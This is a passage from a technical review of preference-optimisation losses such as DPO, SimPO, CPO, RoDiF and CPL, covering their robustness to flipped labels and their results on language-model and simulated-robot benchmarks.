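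On the chat dataset UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of labels reduced Mistral-7B's win rate from 90.6% to 82.7% under DPO and from 91.1% to 87.7% under ROPO. At 40% flips, changing only the loss gave a win rate of 86.3%, adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding the replacement pairs lowered it slightly. These results suggest that most of the benefit came from the loss, although Liang and colleagues attribute most of it to filtering.

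Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair, using logistic regression on reply lengths, likelihoods and the policy's margin. Their method, FA-DPO, minimises

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p_\theta + \varepsilon_x(1-p_\theta)\big], \qquad p_\theta = \sigma(\beta m)$$

where $m$ is the recorded margin. If $\varepsilon_x$ exceeds one half, the update reverses the label. In the Pythia test where rDPO fell below chance, FA-DPO reached 70.8%. In this test FA-DPO used only reply lengths, although the flips also depended on likelihoods and margins. The test still suited it, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic model and FA-DPO fits a model of the same kind.

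In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) divide each pair's weight between "clean", "flipped" and "tie", according to how its margin compares with the recent average. The tie share pulls the margin towards zero, which suits close calls better than pushing it in either direction. They trained on UltraFeedback without adding flips and compared each method's replies with those of plain DPO. For Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO won 61.4% of comparisons and ROPO 58.9%. rDPO and label smoothing, which assume one flip rate for every pair, won 48.8% and 46.3%, so that assumption did not help on ordinary data.

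These methods are circular when raters consistently follow a different rule from the intended one. The policy learns the raters' bias early in training, so the labels that then contradict its margin are the ones without that bias.

### Anchoring to a reference

The first-update example suggests that a good reference itself protects against flips. *ADPO* (Wang, 2025) tests this, although under another name. ADPO, or anchored DPO, is the DPO loss with an optional soft label, which is a probability instead of a definite winner. The paper's "standard DPO" baseline sets $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ to zero, so the comparison is between the same logistic loss with and without a reference.

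Wang used synthetic problems in which a small network chooses among four items, and measured the probability the network gave the best one. With 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped, the loss without a reference scored 0.70, 0.66 and 0.56, and the anchored loss scored 0.79, 0.73 and 0.76. In a separate test with noisy rewards, enlarging the network from about 8,000 to 260,000 parameters raised the anchored score from 0.52 to 0.72, while the score without a reference stayed at 0.42. Wang attributes this to larger networks memorising bad labels.

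The results fit the prediction, but Wang trained the reference on clean data first. The anchored loss therefore had information that the baseline lacked, and the experiment cannot show how much an ordinary reference would help.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) deal with sparse labels instead, by lowering the probability of actions that appear in few comparisons. This raised the average return in a small grid world from 0.570 to 0.609, but preference accuracy on text stayed at 58%.

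### RoDiF's voting loss

RoDiF is the only one of these repairs that its designers tested on robot tasks. In simulation, it kept most of its gains with 30% of labels flipped. Vatsa and colleagues derive it from a geometric picture in which each comparison divides the possible policies into those that agree with its label and those that do not. If all labels are correct, the policy that the rater wants agrees with every one of them. If even one label is wrong, requiring agreement with every label rules that policy out. With three comparisons and one wrong label, the policy is retained by keeping all those that agree with at least two labels.

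The practical loss replaces this yes-or-no count with soft votes. For $N$ comparisons with scaled margins $z_i$,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\sum_i \hat V_i - \nu(1-\gamma)N}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \hat V_i = \sigma(z_i/\alpha)$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how sharp the votes are, and $\nu$ is a scaling factor close to 1. The conservativeness level $\gamma$, unrelated to SimPO's target, is the user's upper estimate of the share of wrong labels.

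Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, 300 of them flipped, with $\alpha = \nu = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. The policy starts at the reference, so every vote is 0.5 and the total is 500. Training raises the total until it nears 700 and then almost stops. A policy that satisfies all the correct labels and none of the flipped ones reaches that total, so memorising the flipped labels would barely reduce the loss. With $\gamma = 0$, training would keep pushing the policy to fit the flipped pairs.

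Each vote is one minus a sigmoid loss, so RoDiF also has the symmetry that Nishimori and colleagues study. A comparison has the most influence at a margin of zero, where the slope of its vote is 0.25, and little at −4, where the slope is 0.018. A wrong label therefore has little effect on a policy that already disagrees strongly with it. However, the total counts votes for correct and flipped labels equally, so a policy could also reach 700 by satisfying 500 correct labels and 200 flipped ones. Vatsa and colleagues prove that the desired policy is among the solutions, but they do not prove that training will find it.

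$\gamma$ can be set too low or too high. Vatsa and colleagues found that it should match or slightly exceed the true error rate, and that 0.8 was far too high when 20% of labels were wrong. They say this setting failed because it discarded valid trajectories. The cause may be simpler. Under the formula, $\gamma = 0.8$ puts the threshold at 200 votes, and the untrained policy already has 500, which leaves almost no gradient to learn from.

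## Controlled simulation: the same losses on two legged robots

The calculations so far predict how each loss should respond to a poor reference, continuous actions and wrong labels. Alfano and colleagues tested the losses on simulated robots in a study presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They knew the true reward of every run, so they could add a known amount of label error and measure how much it hurt performance.

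### Teaching a walking robot to spare one leg

Ant begins with a policy that already walks well on four legs. On Three-Legged Ant, the task that penalises use of the fourth leg, this original agent earns an average reward of 1700. A separate target agent, which learned Three-Legged Ant directly, earns 3900. Preference training has to move the original agent from 1700 towards 3900, using 1,280 pairs of runs by these two agents. The datasets differ in how the runs are paired and labelled:

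- **Clean:** every pair has one run from each agent.
- **Flipped:** the pairs are the same, but each label has a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being swapped.
- **Mixed-quality:** chance decides which agent produces each run. About a quarter of the pairs compare two target runs, a quarter compare two original runs, and half compare one of each.

Training with CPO, ORPO, SLiC-HF or plain supervised learning on the winners took 12 passes through the pairs. Training with DPO or IPO took ten supervised passes, then two with the loss itself. Alfano and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each loss and dataset, trained 25 robots with the best ones, and averaged the true reward.

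Tuning the losses separately, perhaps along with other changes, reversed one of the study's conclusions. An early version, *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024), used a single set of settings tuned for ORPO and reported that ORPO largely outperformed DPO everywhere. In the final version, DPO beat ORPO on four of the five Ant datasets.

| Loss | Clean | Mixed-quality | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
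|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 3683 ± 78 | 3117 ± 185 | 2314 ± 752 | 118 ± 715 | −3828 ± 341 |
| IPO | 3618 ± 44 | 2937 ± 85 | 3162 ± 66 | 2392 ± 136 | 1133 ± 115 |
| DPO | 3528 ± 58 | 2766 ± 89 | 3082 ± 80 | 2530 ± 97 | 1519 ± 140 |
| CPO | 3450 ± 55 | 2322 ± 208 | 2967 ± 58 | 2427 ± 44 | 2000 ± 35 |
| Supervised only | 3287 ± 62 | 2344 ± 40 | 2733 ± 45 | 2345 ± 37 | 2049 ± 33 |
| SLiC-HF | 3255 ± 66 | 2478 ± 54 | 2329 ± 289 | 1964 ± 116 | 1135 ± 224 |
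| ORPO | 3087 ± 322 | 2500 ± 71 | 2841 ± 50 | 2359 ± 43 | 1953 ± 37 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. SimPO's lead over IPO on clean data is only 65 points, with a standard error of about 90, so the two are effectively tied. At 30% flips, SimPO finished about 5,500 points below the agent it was supposed to improve, a collapse far too large to be chance. At 10% flips, its standard error of 752 implies a standard deviation of about 3,760 between robots. Few robots can have scored much above 3,900, so the average probably combines many good scores with a few disastrous ones.

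The scores depend on more than the loss formula, as another baseline, R-DPO, shows. R-DPO is DPO with a penalty on length, and the penalty cancels when both runs last 1,000 steps. The two losses should therefore perform alike, but R-DPO scored 2606 on clean data, 922 points below DPO. Tuning or implementation must account for the difference, so gaps of a few hundred points between other losses are weak evidence about their formulas.

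### Why flips and mixed quality favour different losses

Supervised training copies the winners, so its score depends on which agent produced them. On the mixed-quality data, the original agent wins only when it faces itself, so it produces about 25% of the winners. The score of supervised training falls as that share rises, from 3287 at 0% to 2733 at 10%, 2345 at 20%, 2344 at 25% and 2049 at 30%. The 25% result, from the mixed-quality data, fits this trend even though the labels in that dataset are essentially correct.

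Losses on the margin respond differently. When both runs in a pair come from the same agent, they are about equally likely on average, so the pushes from many such pairs largely cancel. Flipped pairs consistently push in the wrong direction. On mixed-quality data, DPO, IPO and SimPO scored between 422 and 773 points above supervised training, while CPO scored about the same as supervised training. At 30% flips, DPO and IPO scored 530 and 916 points below supervised training. Both had started with ten supervised passes, so preference training probably undid some of what the robots had learned.

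At 30% flips, CPO scored 2000, the best of the established preference losses but no better than imitation alone. It closed about 14% of the gap between the original agent and the target agent, compared with 80% on clean data. The supervised term prevented a collapse, but the preference term added nothing measurable at this flip rate.

### Learning to hop from scratch

The other robot, Hopper, has one leg and starts with a randomly initialised policy. An expert with an average reward of 2100 and a poor agent with an average of 900 generated 5,120 pairs. Alfano and colleagues tested five losses.

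| Loss | Clean | Mixed-quality | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1796 ± 78 | 458 ± 82 | 693 ± 131 |
| IPO | 2049 ± 13 | 1606 ± 91 | 739 ± 118 |
| CPO | 2078 ± 12 | 1078 ± 35 | 1813 ± 33 |
| ORPO | 2022 ± 15 | 1039 ± 20 | 1710 ± 33 |
| SimPO | 2027 ± 15 | 1460 ± 94 | 1794 ± 65 |

With 10% of preferences flipped, the two losses that use a reference scored below the poor agent, while the three without one stayed above 1700. On Ant, DPO and IPO had scored higher than CPO and SimPO at the same flip rate.

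On mixed-quality data, Alfano and colleagues' scores contradict their statement that only SimPO significantly beat the poor agent. IPO averaged more than SimPO, and CPO and ORPO finished about five and seven standard errors above 900. IPO and SimPO did better than the losses with a supervised term, as they did on Ant, but DPO did not.

The final version stops at 10% flips on Hopper, but the early version went further with ORPO, whose score fell to 662 at 20% and 623 at 30%. A supervised term therefore does not guarantee robustness to noise. The early version also varied the quality of the agent that the expert was compared with:

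| Average reward of the other agent | ORPO, no flips | ORPO, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2003 | 1519 |
| 1800 | 2043 | 1936 |
| 2100 (also the expert) | 2070 | 2112 |

Imitating the wrong run does little harm when that run is nearly as good, as theory predicted. Whether errors are random or mostly on close calls seems to matter less. With agents averaging 2100 and 1800, ORPO's score fell to 1884 when the judge was wrong about 15% of the time, mostly on runs with similar rewards, and to 1936 when random flips brought the total error rate to about 14%. Results in the final version also showed no marked difference between the two kinds of error.

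### How the predictions fare

SimPO's results are harder to explain because the paper gives conflicting accounts of how it was trained. Alfano and colleagues list SimPO with DPO and IPO among the losses that had ten supervised passes first, but elsewhere they attribute its collapse to having neither a supervised term nor a supervised stage.

If SimPO had the supervised stage, it started preference training on Ant from about the same policy as DPO. With 30% of the pairs flipped, that policy would have scored roughly 2000, and two passes through the pairs then lowered the score to −3828. The main remaining difference from DPO would be the missing reference. The drop would then fit the earlier flipped-pair calculation, in which a reference protects a policy that already favours the better outputs.

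If SimPO had no supervised stage, it differed from DPO in that stage as well as in its loss, and the flipped-pair calculation applies only later in training. The original agent's policy assigns higher probability to its own runs than to the target agent's. Correct pairs would therefore start with more weight than flipped ones, and the flipped pairs would gain influence only as the robot improved.

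On either account, SimPO is the only loss in the Ant table with neither a reference nor a supervised term, and the only one with a negative average. Its score of −3828 is far below those of both agents that generated the data, so the policy must have moved to behaviour that neither of them showed. This fits the one-motor calculation, where a memorised flip pushes the mean away from the good command without limit. By the same calculation, SimPO could also overshoot on clean data, because all the losers there come from one agent. Its clean score of 3683 shows no sign of that, though overshooting may be harmless on this task if it only makes the robot avoid the leg more strictly.

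Hopper provides the random-start test proposed earlier. Nothing in SimPO's formula directly raises the winner's likelihood, yet it reached 2027 on clean data and 1794 with flips. This suggests that the reference caused DPO's and IPO's trouble. But IPO scored 2049 on clean data with a reference in its loss, so a reference alone does not prevent learning. The calculations also do not explain why 10% flips hurt IPO so much, because on average they reduce its target margin by only a fifth. With a supervised stage, the reference would imitate the noisy winners instead of being a random network, and the paper does not clearly describe that stage for Hopper.

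SimPO may also have withstood the flips because of the shape its target margin gave the loss, and not because it lacks a reference. Alfano and colleagues set this margin, $\gamma$, to 10 on Hopper because lower values significantly limited performance. At this setting, the loss is nearly linear until the scaled margin exceeds about 5. The gradient weight stays above 0.99 in that range, so correct and flipped pairs have almost equal influence for much of training.

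DPO and IPO use the reference in the same way but get different results, so the shape of the loss also matters. On mixed-quality Hopper data, IPO, which uses a squared loss, scored 1606 and DPO scored 458. IPO also did better on clean Hopper data, but it did worse than DPO on Ant with 30% of the labels flipped.

### Two lessons and a linear loss

Alfano and colleagues conclude from the Ant results that a supervised term protects against noise. The CPO and ORPO results support this, but SLiC-HF also has a supervised term and fell to 1135 with 30% of preferences flipped. RRHF, an older ranking loss with a supervised term, fell to 330.

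These low scores probably result from the tuning. A loss with an adjustable supervised weight becomes almost pure imitation when that weight is large enough, and pure imitation scored 2049. A search that included large weights should therefore have found settings for SLiC-HF that scored about as well. Either the supervised weight was fixed or the search covered too narrow a range.

The other lesson is that a loss should keep raising the winner's likelihood relative to the loser's even after the winner has become more likely. The evidence comes from three losses that differ mainly in where they stop. RRHF stops as soon as the winner is ahead, SLiC-HF stops at a margin of $\delta$, and the linear loss LPO is SLiC-HF with an infinite $\delta$, so it never stops.

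| Loss | Stops pushing at a margin of | Clean | Mixed-quality | 10% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 0 | 2789 | 2245 | 1730 | 330 |
| SLiC-HF | $\delta$ | 3255 | 2478 | 2329 | 1135 |
| LPO | Never | 3774 | 2841 | 3617 | 1569 |

Scores rise with the stopping point on every dataset. However, SLiC-HF with a very large $\delta$ would be the same loss as LPO, so part of SLiC-HF's deficit again comes from the settings. A finite target can also work well, since IPO has one and nearly tied for first among the established losses on clean data.

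LPO's score at 10% flips, 650 points above CPO's, fits the theory of symmetric losses. Its push on the margin is constant, so it never gives a flipped pair more weight than a correct one. In the one-motor example, where 0.2 is the better command and 0 the worse one, the average LPO objective at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ is

$$[\lambda(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon]\,\log \pi(0.2) + [\lambda\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)]\,\log \pi(0)$$

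Choosing $\lambda = (1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ removes the second term, so the mean settles at exactly 0.2. This $\lambda$ is 9 at 10% flips and about 2.3 at 30%. LPO fell to 1569 on Ant at 30% flips, although by this calculation a well-tuned LPO should lose nothing. The calculation assumes that errors average out within each state, but the Ant runs visit different states after the first step, and the network has many chances to memorise individual labels over 12 passes.

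### Searching for better losses

Alfano and colleagues also looked for new losses by computer. Their framework, Mirror Preference Optimization (MPO), replaces the KL penalty in the derivation of DPO with a Bregman divergence. This is a family of measures of difference, each based on a convex function $h$:

$$D_h(\pi, \pi') = h(\pi) - h(\pi') - \langle \nabla h(\pi'),\, \pi - \pi' \rangle$$

It is the height of $h$ at $\pi$ above the tangent drawn at $\pi'$. Repeating the derivation with this penalty gives

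$$r(y) = \beta\,\phi^{-1}(\pi^*(y)) - \beta\,\phi^{-1}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + c$$

where $\phi^{-1}$ is an increasing function determined by $h$, and $c$ is the same for both runs in a pair. The KL divergence makes $\phi^{-1}$ a logarithm, which leads back to DPO. A one-stage version drops the reference, adds a term for the winner and maximises

$$\psi(\pi(y_w)) + \lambda\, g\big(\phi^{-1}(\pi(y_w)) - \phi^{-1}(\pi(y_l))\big)$$

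The functions $\psi$ and $g$ must also be increasing. ORPO is the case where $\psi$ is a logarithm, $\phi^{-1}$ is the log-odds and $g$ is $\log\sigma$.

The search represents each unknown function by a small neural network whose output can only increase as its input increases. In every generation, it makes 128 random changes to the networks' parameters and tries each change in both directions, giving 256 candidate losses. It trains a robot with each loss, measures the robot's average true reward over 100 runs, and shifts the parameters towards the changes that helped. A search on Ant runs for 256 generations and so trains 65,536 robots.

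The best result on noisy data came from a search at 30% flips that could also change $g$. The loss it found scored 3931 on clean data, level with the target agent, and 3834, 3735 and 3417 at 10%, 20% and 30% flips. A search on mixed-quality data found a loss that scored 3627 there, compared with 3117 for SimPO. In simplified form, with $\Delta$ for the log-likelihood of the winner minus that of the loser, the two objectives are

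$$\text{30\% flips:}\quad 0.82\,\log\pi(y_w) + \max\big(1.39\,\Delta_+^2,\; 0.12\,\Delta\big)$$

$$\text{mixed-quality:}\quad 0.82\,\log\pi(y_w) + 1.7\,\Delta + 0.33\,\Delta^2 + 0.36\,\Delta^3$$

Here $\Delta_+$ is $\Delta$ when positive and zero otherwise. The paper prints a plain square, but that would reward the policy for making a wrong ordering worse, and Alfano and colleagues describe a loss that relies only on imitation when the loser is ahead. The slopes show how strongly each objective pushes the margin, apart from its supervised term:

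| $\Delta$ | Logistic loss, $\beta = 1$ | Found at 30% flips | Found on mixed-quality data |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0 | 4.70 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.78 | 3.44 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 5.56 | 7.34 |

Unlike the logistic loss, the loss found at 30% flips does not use the preference signal from pairs that the policy orders wrongly, and it pushes hardest on pairs already in the right order. In the mixed-quality data, every label that compares the two agents is essentially correct, so the loss found on that data can push on all pairs. Both losses push harder as the margin grows, so neither is likely to be safe outside the range of margins covered in the search.

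When Alfano and colleagues fixed $g$ at $\log\sigma$, the one-stage search always found a variant of CPO with different weights. The variant found at 10% flips scored 3279 at 30% flips, against 2000 for CPO. If the simplification is accurate, most of CPO's weakness on noisy data came from its settings. They describe the weight on the supervised term as low for noisy data and high for mixed-quality data, which contradicts the lesson they draw from it. The description appears to be reversed, because the variant found on mixed-quality data fell to −3967 at 30% flips, much as SimPO did.

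The search uses the true reward, which preference training normally lacks. Anyone able to measure it for thousands of robots could train one by reinforcement learning, as the target agent was. Tuning the baselines also relied on the true reward. Each dataset contains runs from only two agents, so a policy can do well by learning a single distinction between them. The loss found at 30% flips transferred to the other Ant datasets without retuning, but they all involve the same robot and the same two agents.

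Alfano and colleagues then used the two lessons to write a loss by hand. It moves gradually from imitation to SimPO as the completed fraction of training, $t$, goes from 0 to 1, and maximises

$$(1-\alpha(t))\,\log\pi(y_w) + \alpha(t)\,\log\sigma(\beta\Delta - \gamma)$$

With $\alpha(t) = t^2$, it scored 3625 on clean Ant data, 3088 on mixed-quality data, 3443 with 10% flips and 1988 with 30%. This schedule avoided SimPO's collapse even though the supervised term vanishes by the end of training. Alfano and colleagues then tested the same loss on text.

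## Offline control benchmarks: preferences over stretches of behaviour

The two runs in an Ant pair start from the same state and last a whole episode. In offline control, a policy learns from fixed recordings without further practice. The datasets more often pair segments cut from longer runs. One segment might show a robot arm reaching for a drawer, while the other shows an arm already pulling the handle. A rater may prefer the second for its actions or only because it starts further into the task. An action's effects can also appear after the segment ends, as when an arm grips the handle badly and the drawer slips a second later.

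### Two models of the rater

The summed-reward model applies Bradley-Terry to the total reward in each segment. The total includes a discount factor $\gamma$, at or slightly below 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) object to this model using the earlier example of two segments that both miss the goal. The model treats the segments as equal, although only one moves towards the goal.

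The regret model scores each action by how much future reward it gives up. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected future reward from state $s$ under the best policy, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the same quantity if the robot takes action $a$ first. The difference $A^* = Q^* - V^*$ is the advantage of the action, and regret is the advantage with its sign reversed. For segments $\zeta_w$ and $\zeta_l$, the model is

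$$P(\zeta_w \succ \zeta_l) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t}\gamma^t A^*(s_t^w, a_t^w) - \sum_{t}\gamma^t A^*(s_t^l, a_t^l)\Big)$$

If a robot in a corridor earns 10 on the step that reaches the goal and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the best policy from five steps away is worth $10 \times 0.9^4$, or 6.56. Two steps towards the goal have no regret, and two steps away from it have a total regret of 2.26. The models' predictions differ even more when the starting points differ, as when one robot starts five steps away and takes three steps towards the goal, while another starts next to the goal, steps back, returns and then reaches it.

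| First segment | Second segment | First preferred, summed reward | First preferred, regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away from it | 50% | 91% |
| Three good steps from far away | A wasteful arrival from nearby | 0.03% | 87% |

If the physics is deterministic, a segment of $k$ steps satisfies

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^k V^*(s_k) - V^*(s_0)$$

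The regret model thus adds the value of the state where a segment ends and subtracts the value of the state where it starts. When two runs share a starting state and continue to the end of the episode, the starting values cancel and the final values are zero. The two models then agree, so the choice between them matters little for the Ant pairs.

Neither the summed-reward model nor the regret model of preferences is settled. Hejna and colleagues cite earlier work in which summed reward failed to match real human preferences, but the regret model assumes raters can judge how well the best policy would do from every state. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) still builds its theory on summed reward. Methods that learn a reward function first also remain in use. One of them, *OPRIDE* (2026), scored 93.3 on a simulated bin-picking task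 where other ways of learning the reward scored between 31.9 and 84.7.

### From maximum-entropy control to CPL

Contrastive Preference Learning, or CPL, is the loss that Hejna and colleagues derive from the regret model. They start from maximum-entropy control, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

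The temperature $\alpha$ sets the value of variety, and $V^*$ and $Q^*$ now include this bonus. Within a single state, the best policy maximises the average of $Q^*(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s)$. This is the regularised problem from the derivation of DPO with a uniform reference, so the solution is again exponential:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad V^*(s) = \alpha \log \int e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}\,da$$

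Taking logarithms gives $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. The advantage in the regret model is therefore the policy's own log-likelihood, up to a constant factor. Substituting it and fitting by maximum likelihood gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w) - \sum_t \gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)\Big]\Big)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the value used in the experiments, this loss is the preference part of CPO with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. CPO dropped the reference to save memory, whereas here its absence follows from a model of the rater. The derivation works one state at a time, so the policy never has to control which state comes next, and this avoids a weakness of DPO when transitions are random.

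DPO is the special case in which every segment is one step long and the two segments being compared start from the same state. With no next state, $Q^*$ is the reward and the advantage is $r(s,a) - V^*(s)$. $V^*(s)$ cancels when one advantage is subtracted from the other, which leaves a Bradley-Terry model on rewards. Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for leaving a reference policy turns $\alpha\log\pi_\theta$ into $\alpha\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which gives the DPO loss. With longer segments, the same replacement gives a multi-step version of DPO.

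Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy if preferences follow the regret model, the data are unlimited and the network is flexible enough. They also prove that CPL learns an optimal policy for some reward function, however little data it has. That guarantee is weak, because their proof shows that every policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward $\alpha\log\pi$.

### A smaller weight on the loser

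When data are limited, CPL, like every loss that depends only on the margin, can assign the same loss to policies with different action probabilities. In an example from Hejna and colleagues, there are three actions, but the data compare only the first two, and each wins half the time. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) therefore have the same loss.

Wu and colleagues object that the loss constrains only the sum over steps, so longer segments also leave each step's contribution undetermined. Many overlapping comparisons would determine which steps matter, but a recorded dataset usually contains far more combinations of state and action than comparisons.

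Hejna and colleagues multiply the loser's summed log-likelihood by a constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, and use 0.5 in their main experiments. Write $W$ and $L$ for the two sums. The quantity inside the logistic function becomes

$$\alpha(W - \kappa L) = \alpha\big[(1-\kappa)\,W + \kappa\,(W - L)\big]$$

This amounts to adding a supervised term on the winner inside the logistic function. If both log-likelihoods fall together, the loss now rises. In the three-action example with $\alpha = 1$, the average loss was 0.69 for both policies. With $\kappa = 0.5$, it is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training favours the recorded actions without a reference.

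This change only partly fixes the problem for continuous actions. In the one-motor example, where 0.2 beats 0, setting $\kappa = 0.5$ makes the mean settle at a finite value, but that value is 0.4, which is beyond the preferred action and the same as for LPO with $\lambda = 2$. When the winner and loser belong to different states, the network can still reduce the loser's density without limit. Hejna and colleagues prove only that the change breaks ties in favour of recorded actions.

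They also tried a separate imitation term and the multi-step DPO, whose reference policy was trained to imitate the recordings. They chose down-weighting because it performed best.

### Six tasks for a robot arm

MetaWorld is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Hejna and colleagues chose six and trained a policy for each, aiming for a success rate of about 50%. They recorded 2,500 episodes per task with added noise in the actions, and cut out segments of 64 steps. They labelled preferences by each segment's regret, which they calculated from the value estimates of an oracle, a reinforcement-learning agent trained until it always succeeded. A dense dataset contains comparisons of every pair among 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million in total. A sparse dataset has 20,000 segments and only 10,000 comparisons.

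They compared CPL with three main alternatives:

- **Supervised training** imitates all segments, then only the winners.
- **P-IQL** learns a reward function from the preferences, then uses implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement-learning method, to find a policy.
- **PPO** also learns a reward function, but improves the policy through 3.84 million further steps of practice in the simulator.

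When policies observed the state directly, CPL beat the other methods on five of the six tasks with sparse comparisons. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, despite having four times as much data in the sparse setting and 25 times as much in the dense one. With camera images and dense comparisons, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one. With images and sparse comparisons, the two performed about equally well. CPL needed 2.1 million parameters and 10.2 hours of training on images, compared with 9.6 million and 16.5 hours for P-IQL.

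In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), Cho, Ju and colleagues later reran the original CPL code on the same state-based data. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Recorded policy | CPL, dense | Rerun, dense | CPL, sparse | Rerun, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 55.6 | 80.0 | 76.0 | 83.2 | 69.1 |
| Button Press | 15.6 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 29.8 | 25.5 |
| Door Open | 54.0 | 80.0 | 75.5 | 77.9 | 74.4 |
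| Drawer Open | 60.1 | 83.6 | 87.6 | 79.1 | 80.9 |
| Plate Slide | 34.4 | 61.1 | 45.3 | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Sweep Into | 42.3 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 81.2 | 80.5 |

CPL improved on the recorded policy in every case, and only Plate Slide was clearly lower in both reruns. CPL's average success rate was 67% with dense comparisons and 68% with sparse ones, although Hejna and colleagues write that it does even better with dense comparisons. Dense labelling therefore made up for having one eighth as many segments. In a separate test with a fixed 5,000 segments, more comparisons per segment helped CPL on every task except Plate Slide. P-IQL sometimes got worse, apparently because its reward model no longer fitted the labels.

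The experiment favoured CPL because the labels followed the regret model by construction and came from an agent that had already solved the task. Each label therefore contained information about consequences beyond the end of the segment, which CPL would otherwise have no way to learn. The scores are also the peaks of averaged learning curves, so reaching them requires measuring true success and stopping training at the right moment.

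CPL normally began by imitating all the recorded segments. This pretraining helped in some cases and hurt in others. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it helps when unfamiliar actions are dangerous and the policy should stay close to the recordings.

### Human preferences on walking robots

D4RL is a standard collection of recordings for offline control, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Hejna and colleagues used its one-legged Hopper and two-legged Walker robots, with either 100 or 500 human preferences per dataset. The medium-expert recordings mix mediocre and expert behaviour, while the medium-replay recordings contain everything a policy did during training until it reached mediocre performance.

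CPL on its own needed more labels than this, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, and used it to label many more pairs. They took this step from DPPO, an earlier method that also learns a policy directly from preferences. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) lists DPPO's scores on the same recordings. Preference Transformer, like P-IQL, learns a reward function first.

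| Recordings | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 | 108.6 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 | 107.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 | 73.2 |

CPL did very well on Hopper medium-expert and badly on Walker medium-replay. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker preferences did not follow the regret model, because a single person had labelled them by rules planned in advance. DPPO does not assume the regret model, and scores a segment by the distance between its actions and the policy's. Yet its results are within three points of CPL's on all four datasets, including Walker medium-replay. The poor Walker results are therefore more likely due to something the two methods share, such as the model that supplied the extra labels or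 the lack of any estimate of future reward.

Behaviour preference regression, the method that Srinivasan and Knottenbelt propose, does estimate future reward. It trains a function $Q$ on the true rewards and a model $\pi_b$ of the recorded behaviour. It then draws two actions from the current policy in the same state and, at the default setting, minimises

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a_2 \mid s)} - \big[Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)\big] - \log\frac{\pi_b(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi_b(a_2 \mid s)}\Big)^2$$

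Each pair has its own finite target, as in Fisch and colleagues' distillation, and both actions share a state, so no segment gains an advantage from where it starts. The method scored 97.4 on Walker medium-replay. This shows that the recordings contain enough information to train a good walker, but it is not evidence that the method learns better from preferences, because it has access to the reward at every step. P-IQL and Preference Transformer also scored above 70 from human labels, which again suggests that the labels were not the main obstacle.

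Estimates of future reward matter most when a policy has to join parts of different recordings. A simpler version of Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's method, which only estimates how well the recorded behaviour would continue, still scored 92.0 on Walker medium-replay. In two large mazes it scored 10.4 and 12.7, while the full version scored 70.3 and 72.1.

### Recording which policy produced each segment

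CPL scores an action as though the best policy would take over immediately afterwards. Cho and colleagues argue that this goes wrong when a dataset mixes recordings from several policies. A good action may lead to a poor outcome because the policy that took it made mistakes later, and training may then attribute the outcome to chance or to the action itself.

Their method, policy-labelled preference learning (PPL), replaces $Q^*$ in the score with $Q^{\pi_b}$, the expected future reward if the recorded policy $\pi_b$ carries on. They prove that

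$$Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha\big[\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \bar{D}(\pi_b \,\|\, \pi^*; s, a)\big]$$

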